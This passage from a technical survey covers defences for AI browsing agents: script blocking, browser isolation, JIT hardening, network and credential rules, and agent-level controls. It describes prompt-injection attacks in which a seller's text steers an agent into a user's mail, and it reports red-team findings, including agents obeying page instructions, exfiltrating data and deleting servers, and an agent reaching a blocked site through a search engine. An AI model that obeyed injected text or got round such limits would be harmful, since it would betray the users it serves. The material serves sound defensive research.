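The researchers first loaded each page normally and noted which script, and which method within it, had sent each request. A method here is a named piece of a script that does one job. They then used two public lists of tracking addresses to label each request as tracking or functional. Finally, they gave every script and method a score:

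score = log₁₀ (tracking requests ÷ functional requests)

Code is classed as tracking if it sends more than 100 tracking requests for each functional one (a score above 2), and as functional if it sends more than 100 functional requests for each tracking one (a score below −2). Anything in between is mixed. On intuit.com, for example, a script named `utag.js` sent 132 tracking requests and 160 functional ones, so its score is close to zero and it counts as mixed. Within it, the method `loader` sent 131 tracking requests and one functional request, while `fireCORS` sent one tracking request and 159 functional ones. Blocking the whole script would disable both methods, although `loader` sent all but one of the tracking requests.

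The researchers then loaded all the pages again under each of several blocking rules. The counts of requests that remained work out as follows:

| What the browser blocked | Tracking requests left | Functional requests left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| All scripts | 23% | 76% |
| Tracking scripts | 30% | 95% |
| Mixed scripts | 86% | 92% |
| Tracking and mixed scripts | 30% | 91% |
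| Tracking methods only | 30% | 96% |

Blocking only the tracking methods removed as much tracking as blocking every tracking and mixed script, and kept more functional requests. The request totals understate the difference for a visitor, because a single missing request can disable a menu, so two testers spent 85 hours comparing 383 of the sites by hand. Blocking whole tracking and mixed scripts caused major breakage on 118 sites (31%) and minor breakage on another 68. Blocking only the tracking methods caused major breakage on 29 (8%) and minor breakage on another 45. The Washington Post's site, for example, crashed when whole scripts were blocked but worked normally when only the tracking methods were.

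The software blocks an unwanted method crudely, by renaming it so that any call to it fails with an error. Web pages tolerate this well, since the average page in the study already had more than one severe error before any blocking. But site owners can make blocking harder by mixing wanted and unwanted code. The share of mixed scripts rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 14.6% in 2022, and about 6% of methods were also mixed.

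For an agent, selective blocking works well for removing advertising and tracking code, and with it scripts from many outside companies. It is much weaker against a deliberate attack. The labels depend on lists of known tracking addresses, which won't include a new attacker's address. An attacker who controls a script can also put harmful code into a method that the page needs. And the researchers had to run each page once without protection to find out what to block.

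### What the code doesn't contain

Even perfect script analysis would do little to prevent prompt injection, one of the four harms. On the kettle page, an analyser can trace the description from the shop's server to the page and confirm that `append` inserts it as plain text. The browser would therefore display any HTML or script the seller had included as text, without running it. Security guides recommend writing code this way, and the analyser would correctly approve it.

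Analysing `shop.js` before running it can't reveal what the seller's description will say. The seller's sentence telling AI assistants to open the user's mail arrives as data in the variable `words`, so the file is identical whether the description is honest or an attack. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) makes the same point about sanitizers, the filters that strip executable code from text before a site displays it. An injected sentence passes through these filters because it contains no code.

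Dynamic analysis can capture a sentence once it arrives, even if a script assembles it from fragments. But another program then has to judge English rather than code, deciding whether the sentence is an instruction to the agent or an ordinary part of a product description. The server can also send a harmless description during the check and a different one to the agent.

Instrumentation can record which script put each piece of text on the page, which might help an agent decide how far to trust that text. Browsers don't track this well on their own. On 1,270 real pages, Iqbal found that the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% of the elements from outside companies to the site itself. Iqbal's tool corrects this by tying every change in the DOM to the responsible script. But it treats whatever the site's own scripts deliver as trusted, and on the kettle page the shop's own script inserts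 the seller's words, so the tool would attribute the injected sentence to the shop. To label the sentence correctly, the tool would need the information that outside sellers write the descriptions in the shop's database, which the page's code may not include.

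## The case for running pages in an isolated, disposable browser

An operator who can't tell harmful scripts from harmless ones can run all of them where they can do little damage. The agent's browser runs on a machine, usually a virtual one, that holds no passwords, private files or access keys, and the operator destroys the machine after the task. The agent gets the whole kettle page, with the price, reviews and description, and can click, scroll and fill in forms. If a script takes over the browser, the attacker controls only that machine until the operator destroys it.

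The boundary around an isolated browser stays the same from page to page, so engineers can study it, test it and keep it small, whereas script analysis has to deal with new code on almost every page. The boundary also holds against attacks that nobody has seen before, unless they include a way through it. Operators can also nest several boundaries, so that an attacker needs a different bug for each.

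Destroying the machine after each task adds protection that isolation alone doesn't provide. Malicious software can't survive into the next task, even if the operator never noticed it, and a cookie from one task can't identify the agent in the next. But destroying the machine can't recall data that a script has already sent, or cancel an order. It also doesn't protect pages that share a machine from each other. If the agent opens a hostile page and then the user's webmail in the same browser, an attacker who controls the browser can read the mail. A cautious operator can use a new machine for each site instead of each task, though this means starting more machines.

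### Where the browser can run

The options below go roughly from the weakest boundary to the strongest. The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls files, memory and network connections. Programs send it requests through system calls.

| Where the page's scripts run | What they share with the operator's other programs | What an attacker must break to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated page in the agent's own process | Memory, files and network access | A separation between two sets of JavaScript objects |
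| Ordinary browser | The kernel and the user's account on the machine | The JavaScript engine and the browser's sandbox |
| Browser in a container | The kernel | The engine, the browser's sandbox and the container, often through a kernel bug |
| Browser in gVisor | The kernel, behind a substitute that handles the browser's system calls | The engine, the browser's sandbox, the substitute kernel and the limits around it |
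| Browser in a microVM | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | The engine, the browser's sandbox and that program |
| Remote browser that returns only images or cleaned pages | A network connection | The remote machine's layers, then the software that reads its replies |

The order is approximate. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents, points out that a boundary's security depends on the quality of its implementation as well as its design.

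The least resource-intensive option is to run the page without a browser. jsdom and happy-dom are libraries that imitate a browser's DOM in Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside browsers. Developers use them mainly to test their own pages. An agent's software can load a page into one of them, run its scripts and read the text they add, using far less memory than a browser would. But neither library works out the layout, so the agent can't take a screenshot, and scripts that measure the page get wrong measurements. Scripts also fail if they call a browser function that the library doesn't imitate.

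Neither library is well suited to running hostile scripts. The page's objects share a process with the agent's, separated by little more than a different set of global variables. In JavaScript, nearly every object links back to the function that created it. If one object from the agent's program reaches the page, a script may be able to follow that link, run code as part of the agent's program, and read its access keys and files. jsdom runs all of a page's scripts only if the developer sets an option to "dangerously". Anyone who uses these libraries on untrusted pages should run the whole program inside a stronger isolation boundary.

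An ordinary browser is much safer because it runs page content in separate "renderer" processes with few rights, and attackers usually start in those processes. According to *The V8 Sandbox* (2025), a conference abstract, every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in real use between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption (making the program read or write memory it shouldn't) in a renderer. In 60% of cases, the bug was in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

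Chrome's engineers have therefore added a boundary inside the renderer. The V8 sandbox keeps the engine's objects in one region of memory and replaces the direct memory addresses in them, so a corrupted object can't easily point outside the region. As Groß explains in *Sandboxing V8*, an attacker then needs a V8 bug, a way out of the V8 sandbox, and a way out of Chrome's own sandbox. *The V8 Sandbox* (2026), a later talk abstract, presents this design as a substitute for proving the whole engine correct, which its developers don't attempt.

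Chrome also uses site isolation, which runs different sites in separate operating-system processes. If the kettle page shows an advert in a frame from another site, the advert gets its own process, and an attacker who takes over that process won't find the shop's data in its memory. The extra processes use more memory. Site isolation doesn't separate the shop from an advertising script that the shop loads directly.

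### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives its own files, process list and network, using features called namespaces. Programs in a container run at almost full speed, but they call the same kernel as everything else on the machine. Starting a container takes a little time. *TrEnv-X* (2025), a study of starting short-lived cloud programs faster, found that creating a container's resource limits took 16 to 32 milliseconds and moving its processes under them took another 10 to 50. When 15 containers started at once, setting up their networks took 400 milliseconds.

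gVisor, originally from Google, adds a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the machine's real kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for AI agents in healthcare, explains that this program intercepts every system call from the container. An exploit that depends on a bug in how Linux handles a system call will therefore usually meet gVisor's code instead.

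How much gVisor slows a program down depends on how often the program calls the kernel. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports that gVisor doesn't slow memory access once the memory is mapped. In the healthcare system, opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and reading files in sequence had an overhead of 20% to 40%. These delays would make little difference to an agent that waits 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each reply from its model. Opening 30 connections one after another would add at most 150 milliseconds.

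Ant, the Chinese payments company, got the overhead lower still. gVisor (2021) reports under 1% for 70% of Ant's applications and under 3% for another 25%, though only after engineers had worked on the bottlenecks. None of these figures comes from a browser, which starts many processes and moves a lot of data between them, so an operator should measure Chrome's overhead under gVisor before relying on them. gVisor can also cause compatibility problems. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lighter sandbox for agents' code, gives the example of build tools that depend on fine details of system calls.

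A microVM gives the browser its own kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel must still break the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. *SideKernel* bases its security argument on this. The monitor is an ordinary process on the host, and *TrEnv-X* notes that namespaces and resource limits apply to it as they do to a container. *Tide* (2026), a study of memory use in agents' microVMs, explains that platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B chose microVMs because one host serves agents from many customers, and a shared kernel doesn't isolate those customers from each other well enough.

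MicroVM start-up times depend heavily on the method. *Kata Containers vs gVisor*, by the hosting company Northflank, reports that Kata Containers, which boots a small virtual machine for each workload, takes 150 to 300 milliseconds to start, while gVisor starts in milliseconds. *TrEnv-X* measured 770 to 1,700 milliseconds for a virtual machine that restored a saved state by copying all of its memory. Loading memory only as a program needs it avoids most of that delay.

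Saved states make disposable machines practical, because an operator can save a machine that is ready to browse and start every task from a copy. Programs normally place their code and data at unpredictable memory addresses so that an attacker doesn't know where to aim an exploit. But copies of one saved state share addresses, so an attacker who learns them from one copy can use them against the others.

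Memory is the larger expense. In tests on Firecracker, Amazon's microVM software, three agents that used a browser needed 1,080 to 1,389 MB each, while three simpler agents needed 74 to 199 MB. Some of this memory was wasted on duplicate data. An agent that summarised blogs had about 500 MB of file data in the virtual machine's cache and another 500 MB copy in the host's. The sums are still small. At the price for AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs, a 4 GB machine would cost just under one cent for the 141 seconds that a shopping agent took to choose products. Model fees are also small, so the machines accounted for as much as 42% of the total cost for some agents.

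The same researchers let about ten agents share one browser, each with its own tabs. Average task times fell by 1% to 26%, depending on the agent. But agents that share a browser can accidentally share cookies, and the researchers limited the design to agents that handle no sensitive data. A hostile page that took over the browser would also reach everything the other agents had open in it.

### Remote browsers

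The browser can also run on a separate machine that sends back only a screenshot, or the page's text and links without any scripts. With screenshots, the agent's own machine never has to parse the page. Text and links are easier for most models to read, but the agent's machine then has to parse content that an attacker may have shaped.

An attacker who takes over the remote browser controls its replies, so the receiving software should accept only one simple format and reject anything malformed. The network connection that tools like Playwright use to send commands to Chrome also needs protection, because any program that can reach it can open pages and read what they contain. Sending each click over the network adds a delay, but it is short compared with the wait for the model.

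Neither form of output removes the injected sentence from the seller's description.

### Why Chrome's sandbox is often off in containers

Many developers run headless Chrome in a container and turn off Chrome's own sandbox to make it start. On Linux, Chrome creates new namespaces to confine its renderers, but Docker's default container profile blocks their creation. Chrome then finds no usable sandbox and quits with an error.

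Puppeteer's *Troubleshooting*, a help page for a browser-control library similar to Playwright, gives a switch, `--no-sandbox`, that gets rid of the error. It strongly discourages developers from using the switch and reserves it for content they absolutely trust. Yet further down, its instructions for GitLab's build system and the hosting company Heroku tell developers to use it. Some ready-made containers add the switch automatically. In *Start browser with sandbox enabled*, a user asks how to remove the switch, and a maintainer replies that the project adds it because the container comes without a suitable seccomp profile, a list of the system calls a program may make.

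With the sandbox off, code that takes over a renderer can bypass the broker and do anything the browser's user account in the container can do. It can read the cookies of every site in the browser, ignore the same-origin policy when it uses the network, and search the shared kernel for a bug. Site isolation also loses most of its value, because little prevents one renderer from interfering with another.

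Developers can keep both layers. Browserless' *How to run Puppeteer in Docker without the crashes* suggests giving the container the SYS_ADMIN privilege or using a seccomp profile that allows the call Chrome needs. The profile is the better choice because SYS_ADMIN weakens the container by allowing many other administrative operations. Chrome also has to run as an ordinary user, not as the administrator.

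In a microVM, the operator can let Chrome create namespaces in the virtual machine's own kernel without exposing the host's kernel. Turning off Chrome's sandbox reduces protection fairly little if the machine opens only one site and holds nothing of value. When an agent opens several sites in a container, turning off the sandbox removes the main barrier between them.

### Turning off the just-in-time compiler

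An operator can also make the JavaScript engine harder to attack. V8 first runs a script through an interpreter, which carries out instructions one by one. If a function runs often, a just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates it into faster machine code, based on what the function has done so far. As Ebner explains in *SafeJIT* (2026), if an addition has only ever involved small whole numbers, the compiler produces an instruction for adding such numbers, with checks in case something else turns up. It also removes checks that seem unnecessary, and if it removes one that was needed, the script can corrupt memory.

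*When Flaws Cascade* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces one such flaw from 2020. A faulty optimisation of repeated calculations produced a wrong number. The compiler used that number to work out which positions in an array the script could reach, concluded that all of them were valid, and removed the check on the array's limits. The script could then read and write memory beyond the end of the array.

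Estimates of how many V8 bugs involve the compiler depend on what is counted. According to The Record's *Microsoft announces new 'Super Duper Secure Mode' for Edge*, Microsoft attributed 45% of V8's vulnerabilities in 2019 to the JIT compiler. The V8 team attributes roughly half of the bugs that attackers have exploited to it. In *From Coverage to Causes* (2025), over 57% of the crashing inputs from 220 V8 security reports contained features meant to stress the compiler or the garbage collector, which frees unused memory, but the figure doesn't separate the two.

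Ma and colleagues studied 241 serious vulnerabilities in four engines and traced only 19% to faulty optimisation algorithms, but they put many of the compiler's wrong assumptions about types and number ranges in other categories. Of the 75 vulnerabilities with working attack code, at least 43 (57%) involved the compiler. These 43 passed through several stages of the engine before they corrupted memory. In 39 of them the fault was linked to the compiler, and in the other four attackers needed the compiler to exploit the fault. Turning off the compiler therefore probably removes only about half of the bugs that attackers can exploit.

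Turning off the JIT compiler also makes some of the remaining bugs harder to exploit. The compiler needs memory where it can write and then run new machine code, and such memory is useful to attackers too. Without the compiler, the browser can forbid it. Microsoft's test mode for Edge turned off the compiler and turned on protections that would normally conflict with it.

The V8 team found that Speedometer 2.0, a benchmark that imitates typical web applications, ran about 40% slower without the compiler. Ebner puts the slowdown at 1.5 to 10 times or more for scripts that compute heavily. But Microsoft's Edge team concluded from its own tests that the compiler was no longer crucial to the browser's performance. These findings are compatible if most pages do little heavy computing.

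An agent can probably tolerate the slowdown better than a person, because it spends most of its time waiting. The shopping agent in *TrEnv-X* used 10.3 seconds of processor time in a 140.7-second task. A 40% lower benchmark score means the same work takes about two-thirds longer. If this applied to all the processor time, the task would take 7 seconds longer, or 5%. The blog agent used more processor time, so its task would take about 38 seconds longer, or 20%. Both estimates are likely too high, because some of that processor time went to drawing pages and running the agent's own program.

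Some browsers already offer this setting to people at higher risk. Apple's Lockdown Mode and the strict level of Edge's enhanced security mode turn off the compiler on every site that the user hasn't exempted. Edge's balanced level turns it off only on unfamiliar sites, which would include every site for an agent that starts each task with a new browser.

Ebner suggests another approach, proving that an engine with a compiler can't corrupt memory in the ways attackers rely on. Under one researcher's guidance, AI agents wrote a small engine of this kind in four weeks, with about 6,500 lines of C and 485,000 lines of proof. The formal theorem covers crashes, invalid memory access and malformed system calls, while the wider memory guarantees appear only inside the proof. The engine handles only a subset of JavaScript and couldn't run ordinary web pages.

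### Network rules against SSRF

An empty machine can still do harm if it has access to a private network. The browser needs to reach the public web and should reach nothing else. The rules that enforce this have to be outside the browser, and preferably outside the virtual machine, because an attacker who takes over either one can change the settings inside it.

The operator should block the machine's own addresses (beginning with 127), private network addresses (beginning with 10, 192.168, or 172.16 to 172.31), addresses beginning with 169.254, and the IPv6 equivalents of all these. On the large cloud services, a program can send a request to 169.254.169.254 for information about the machine it runs on, and the reply may include temporary access keys to the operator's account.

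The same-origin policy stops an ordinary page from reading the reply, but it doesn't stop code that has taken over the browser. The operator should therefore block the address and give the machine no permissions in the cloud account, so there are no keys to find.

Scripts can get around the same-origin policy through DNS rebinding. DNS translates host names into numerical addresses. Suppose the kettle seller owns seller.example and the agent opens a page there. At first the name points to the seller's public server, which sends a script. The seller then points the name to 10.0.0.5, a machine on the operator's network, and the script requests another page from seller.example. The scheme, name and port are unchanged, so the browser treats the internal machine as part of the seller's site and lets the script read its reply.

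A proxy, a program that makes connections on the browser's behalf, can prevent this by checking the numerical address at the moment it connects, as a fetch tool should. A firewall must block all traffic from the browser that doesn't go through the proxy. This includes the direct connections browsers can open for video calls, which bypass a proxy for ordinary web traffic. It also includes direct DNS lookups, because a lookup can carry data. If a script looks up 481516.seller.example, the seller's DNS server receives the number 481516 even if the browser never connects to a website.

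These rules stop attacks on internal machines, but a script can still send data to the attacker's own server. An operator could allow only the sites a task needs, but an agent with an open-ended research task can't list them in advance.

### Keeping credentials out of the browser

If a script can send data anywhere, the browser should contain as little private data as possible. A browser profile stores cookies, saved passwords and history. A cookie often serves as proof of login, so anyone who steals it can act as the user without a password. An agent that starts with an empty profile has no logins to steal, and the operator can keep its own access keys on another machine.

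A disposable browser works well for reading public pages. It protects the user less when a task involves their own accounts, because the browser then holds a valid login. The operator can limit the damage by giving the browser a login for one site only, using a separate machine for that site, and ending the login when the task is over. But the site's own scripts, and any outside scripts it loads, can still see what the user would see.

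### Browser Use's move to microVMs

*How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) describes how Browser Use, a company that runs web agents for its customers, keeps its credentials away from those agents. The company began with agents that only browsed, which it ran on AWS Lambda. It then let agents write and run their own code. That code ran in a separate sandbox, but the agent's main program shared servers with the company's public interface. Every software update stopped the running agents, and an agent that used a lot of memory slowed the interface.

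The company then moved each whole agent into its own microVM, which starts in under a second. Lambda already ran on Firecracker microVMs, as *SideKernel* notes, so the move did little to strengthen the boundary. The more important change was that the agent's machine now receives only three values from outside: a session token, a session number, and the address of the control plane, a service that holds all the real credentials.

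The machine is on a private network and is allowed to contact only the control plane. When the agent needs a reply from a language model, it sends its new messages to the control plane, which adds the earlier conversation, forwards everything with the company's access key, and enforces a spending limit. To store a file, the agent requests a temporary upload address that works only for its session, so it never receives the storage credentials.

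Before any agent code runs, the start-up program gives up its administrator rights and deletes the three values from the settings that other programs on the machine can read. The agent's own process still has to keep the token in memory to send with each request. An attacker who took over that process could probably use the control plane until the session ended, within the spending limit. Cundric argues that the token is useless outside the private network.

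The design adds a network step to every operation, and the company has to deploy three services instead of one. Cundric considers the delay negligible next to the model's response time but gives no measurements. An idle machine sleeps and wakes up for the user's next question instead of being discarded after each request, so any malicious software inside it could persist. Cundric explains where the agent's code runs, but not where its browser runs or how the company filters web traffic, so the account is a better guide to protecting credentials than to preventing SSRF.

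### Chrome's closed test web

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a stricter system, in which the browser cannot reach the real web. Chrome's engineers use it to test auto browse, a feature that lets an agent carry out tasks on websites. On the live web, an agent under test could cause real harm, and pages would change from one test to the next. The engineers therefore created thousands of simulated websites, and each test starts from the same clean state.

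The agent uses headless Chrome inside gVisor. When it opens youtube.com, the sandbox captures the connection before it can reach the internet or an outside DNS server, and sends it to a local proxy, which returns a simulated version of the site. The agent still sees the real address, since a model may behave differently if there are signs of a test.

Chrome would normally detect the substitution, because encrypted sites prove their identity with a certificate from an authority the browser trusts, and the proxy has no such certificate for youtube.com. The engineers therefore added their own authority to the sandboxed Chrome, which lets the proxy create a valid certificate for any site on demand. An attacker on the network can't do this to an ordinary user without administrator access to the user's machine.

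An operator could use the same technique for agents on the live web. A proxy that issues its own certificates can read encrypted requests, so it can apply finer rules than a firewall. For example, it could let the agent read the shop's pages but block the request that places an order. *Sandlock* describes such rules as useful for agents and notes that containers, gVisor and microVMs don't provide them on their own. But the proxy can also read every password and private page that passes through it, so the operator has to protect it at least as carefully as the credentials.

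Building the simulated sites would take people a long time, so Google has AI agents do most of it. One works out what a site needs, another writes the code, and others open the result in a browser and report faults. Because the engineers control every page, they can also hide hostile instructions in an image or a label and see how the agent being tested reacts. The system is suitable only for testing, because an agent can't learn a real shop's prices from a simulated page.

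## The case for limiting the agent instead of the page

A disposable browser confines the code on a page, but not the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent's browser also has access to the user's mail, and the agent obeys the kettle seller's injected sentence and copies a security code from the mail into a review. This attack needs no browser bug, and no script reads another site's data. The sandbox doesn't block it, because the user could have made the same clicks.

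Iqbal compares such an agent to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using authority the outsider lacks. Better training makes models harder to trick, but Iqbal cites OpenAI's view that developers will probably never fully solve prompt injection. Some engineers therefore assume that a page will sometimes trick the model, and they put limits in the surrounding software to reduce the harm the agent can then do.

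### How AI browsers treat the same-origin policy

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested whether browsers with AI agents keep sites isolated from each other. The two University of Washington researchers built small test websites, some showing another site in a frame, and asked each agent to summarise pages, read form fields and type text. They ran the tests by hand in January and February 2026 on Brave Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Perplexity's Comet.

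Four of the seven let the agent read frames from other sites: Atlas in its Agent Mode, Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet. The same-origin policy stops a script on the outer page from doing this. These four agents could also type into pages, so an attacker who manipulates them could use them to send the data out. Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read the contents of a password field, which the screen shows as dots.

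The researchers completed a data theft only on Atlas, where they did it in two ways. In one, a hostile page used the agent to take data from a site in its frame, and in the other, a hostile frame took data from the page around it. The second is more worrying in practice because a framed advert can appear on a page that shows private data, whereas sites rarely show private data inside another site's frame.

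The test was easier than a real attack. The researchers didn't try to write a convincing injection, and to test whether agents follow a page's instructions, they told the agents to do so. Atlas complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full prompt injection attack. That describes the experiment fairly but doesn't answer the researchers' main point that these browsers have no second barrier if an injection works. The refusals came from the models' training, and a better-written injection might overcome them.

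The researchers described the responses from Brave, Google and Microsoft as thoughtful. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Firefox's AI mode was the least risky browser and also the least capable. Its agent receives only the text of a page that the user has asked it to summarise.

One weakness, which required no injection, was that some agents remember earlier chats and combine facts from different sites. Late in the tests, Comet could list the animals a fictional user liked, which it had collected from several test pages. Long after a user leaves a page that impersonates their bank, an agent could repeat a false phone number from that page in the same way.

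*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a separate benchmark. The browsers tested often moved data between sites in violation of the same-origin policy, even when nobody was attacking. The paper also adds an enforcement mechanism to an open-source browser and reports that it slowed the browser only slightly.

In August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five of these products at the Black Hat conference. SC Media reports that the attackers' instructions arrived in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. Together, the attacks made the agents send phishing emails, publish private code, steal passwords and delete cloud servers. One attack took over a whole PC because Comet could read and write local files.

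Google patched every flaw that Zenity reported, and Perplexity fixed the one that exposed local files. In other cases, the companies replied that they couldn't reproduce the flaw, had seen it before or didn't think it worth fixing. OpenAI had already announced that it would retire Atlas. SC Media gives no success rates, so the demonstrations prove only that such attacks are possible.

### Checking what the agent does

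Several teams have designed ways to limit what a browsing agent sees, what it can do, or both.

| Defence | What the agent sees | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| CELLMATE | The whole page | Only what the site's published rules allow for the task |
| Chrome's origin sets and critic | Content from sites relevant to the task | Act on approved sites, if a second model agrees |
| Untrusted-content masking | The page, with placeholders for text by strangers | Use the page normally, and ask limited questions about the hidden text |
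| Prismata | The page, without strangers' text that the task doesn't need | Use only the controls that the task needs |
| INTACT | One element at a time | Only what that element allows, with the user's consent if an outside company controls it |

Useful rules about clicks are hard to write because a click at a given point on the screen may open an email or delete it, depending on what the page shows there. Blocking one route to a site doesn't help much either. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that was blocked from opening a site directly, so it found the site through a search engine and clicked on the result.

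Their system, a Chrome extension, checks the browser's HTTP requests instead. The shop's server receives the same kind of request however the agent reaches the "Buy" button. The website publishes an "agent sitemap" that gives each type of request a name, such as ViewCart, PostReview or PlaceOrder. The site's developers, or a third party that users trust, then write rules that allow an action, forbid it, or allow it only under a condition, such as a total below $50.

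When the user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the smallest set of rules that covers it. This model sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the rules, so a web page can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and the extension blocks everything those rules don't allow. On the kettle task, the extension would let the agent read the shop's pages but block the mail site and the posting of a review. The extension can also count requests, because otherwise an agent with a $50 limit could place two orders of $49.

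The researchers tested the blocking with scripts that attempted 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for managing code, as if an attacker fully controlled the agent. The extension blocked all 12. Each attack required an action that the rules forbade, so the test confirms that the blocking works but doesn't show how well the rules cover realistic attacks.

Choosing the rules is less certain. On 209 tasks, three models from 2025 picked exactly the right set at least 94% of the time for each type of website. In one failure, the model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. On 32 shopping tasks that also required values such as a price limit, the models got everything right 81% to 97% of the time. With the extension, a series of page loads took 7.25% longer with 100 sitemap entries and 15% longer with 300.

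CELLMATE guarantees that the agent can't send a request that the rules forbid, as long as the browser is sound and the sitemap is complete. It doesn't examine what a permitted request contains, so an agent allowed to post comments can include private data in them. It also doesn't cover WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates. It rejects tasks that don't name a website, which rules out "find me a good kettle" and most open-ended research.

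Google's rules for Chrome are coarser but need no work from websites. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read content from origins on the first list, and may read, click and type on pages from origins on the second. Content from any other origin, such as an advert in a frame, never reaches the model. Before the agent can visit a new site, a gating function that receives no web content decides whether the site is relevant to the task. The lists extend the idea behind site isolation, which separates sites inside the browser but not inside the agent's model.

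A second model, called the User Alignment Critic, checks each action before the browser carries it out and blocks those that don't serve the user's request. It receives a description of the action but not the page, so injected text can't reach it directly. Chrome also prompts the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site or signs in with a saved password. It is designed to pause before purchases and messages too, so an agent can't normally finish a purchase unattended. A task may also stall if the gating function rejects a site the agent needs.

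On the kettle task, the gating function should block access to the user's mail. It would help less if the user had also asked the agent to email the price to a friend, because the mail site would then be on the second list. The critic would have to detect that the user hadn't asked for a review containing a security code. The lists also can't separate the seller's description from the shop's own buttons, because both have the shop's origin.

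Google's post gives no error rates for the gating function or the critic. It also says that the first version tracked only the second list, which may explain why, about two months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Gemini reading frames from other sites.

### Hiding what strangers wrote

An agent can't obey instructions it never reads. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how to substitute labelled placeholders for everything that a site's owner can't vouch for. On the kettle page, the agent would see the price, the buttons, and the labels "seller description" and "review" in place of the text by strangers.

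The agent can still get information about the hidden text. It sends a second, "quarantined" model the placeholder's number, a question, and the required type of answer, which can be true or false, a number, a date, or a choice from a fixed list. For each review, the question might be whether the buyer recommends the kettle. The quarantined model may follow an instruction in the review, but the software accepts only an answer of the required type, so the model can't pass on an instruction to open the user's mail.

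The answer can still be wrong, because a hostile review can make the quarantined model misreport what that review says. It can't affect the other reviews, since the model reads each one separately. The danger is greater when the agent has to choose between items, such as code repositories, because one false answer can make it act on the wrong one. The researchers suggest further rules and user confirmation for sensitive actions.

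On ten purpose-built websites, three models from 2025 and 2026 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of the tasks cost less with masking, which the researchers attribute to less clutter on the page. In a separate test with hostile pages, none of the attacks succeeded.

On GitLab, the agent could no longer answer questions such as what new feature someone had requested, because the answer is free text. The agent could do these tasks again once it was allowed to receive text that the user had read and approved. But an agent that summarises forum posts would need this approval constantly, so it would save the user little reading.

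The guarantee requires an honest site owner and a correct label on every element. Labelling GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com by hand took 15 to 30 rules per site. The researchers also had a model infer the labels from each page's structure, with the text removed so that it couldn't mislead the model. The model found all the types of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% of them on Booking.com and just over 10% on GitLab. Iqbal cites a result from the masking study in which a single wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

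*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli et al., 2026) describes a defence that needs no labels from site owners. In the DOM, each button sits inside a chain of containers, and the developer almost always wrote the text in this chain. Prismata shows a model the user's task, one button and the chain above it, and asks whether the task needs that button. The seller's description isn't in the chain above the review form, so it can't influence the decision about the form.

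Sometimes a stranger's text does appear in the chain, for example when a user's display name sits above the button for messaging that user. Prismata therefore also works down the page from the top, using a model to label each container before the model is given the contents. If a container is named "Reviews", everything in it counts as user content, regardless of its wording. Prismata removes strangers' content that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. If its two checks give different results for a button, Prismata applies the stricter one.

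Villa and colleagues tested how often both checks could fail on 5,664 real pages, using models to identify the untrusted content. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, only 1.2% contained anything an agent could click or fill in. In 94 pieces, about 0.1%, there was such a control and no warning sign above it. However, these were ordinary pages, and an attacker can look for the exceptions and put the injected text there.

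In tests with hostile pop-ups, Prismata reduced the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, a relative drop of about 11%. The agent used a small model that failed most tasks even without Prismata, so the drop could be different for a stronger model.

Prismata would let the agent read the kettle's reviews, since the task needs them, but would disable the form for posting one. It wouldn't stop a fake review from convincing the agent that the kettle is good, which Villa and colleagues regard as a moderation problem that predates agents. Prismata also handles only text, so it would need changes to protect an agent that works from screenshots.

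### Tying each action to one element

Masking and Prismata still show a single model everything that remains on the page. If a hostile sentence gets through, it can influence what the agent does anywhere on that page. INTACT, which Iqbal presented in October 2026, avoids this by showing the model one element at a time. For each element, the model receives the user's request, the element's markup and a list of the steps chosen so far, but no text from other elements. The model decides whether the task needs this element and, if so, whether to click it, type into it or select an option.

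Ordinary software then checks the decision against what the element can do in a browser. A link, for example, can open another page. On the kettle page, the model would read the injected sentence only while deciding about the paragraph that contains it. Even if it answered "click", the paragraph would have nothing to click, and the model couldn't choose a different element. This protection works even though INTACT treats the description as the shop's own content, because the shop's script inserted it. If an outside company's script created or changed an element, INTACT also asks for the user's consent before acting on it.

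Iqbal added attacks to copies of 1,091 real home pages and told the model to follow any instructions it found, so the results don't depend on the model's ability to resist attacks. A conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once, followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led the model to propose a step, and each of these steps would at most have reached the user as a request for consent. Nearly all of them came from hostile page elements that contained instructions to use them, such as a fake "Continue" button.

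A user might approve the false button, but requests for approval would have come up in only 112 of the 1,091 tasks without an attack. About half of those involved cookie notices.

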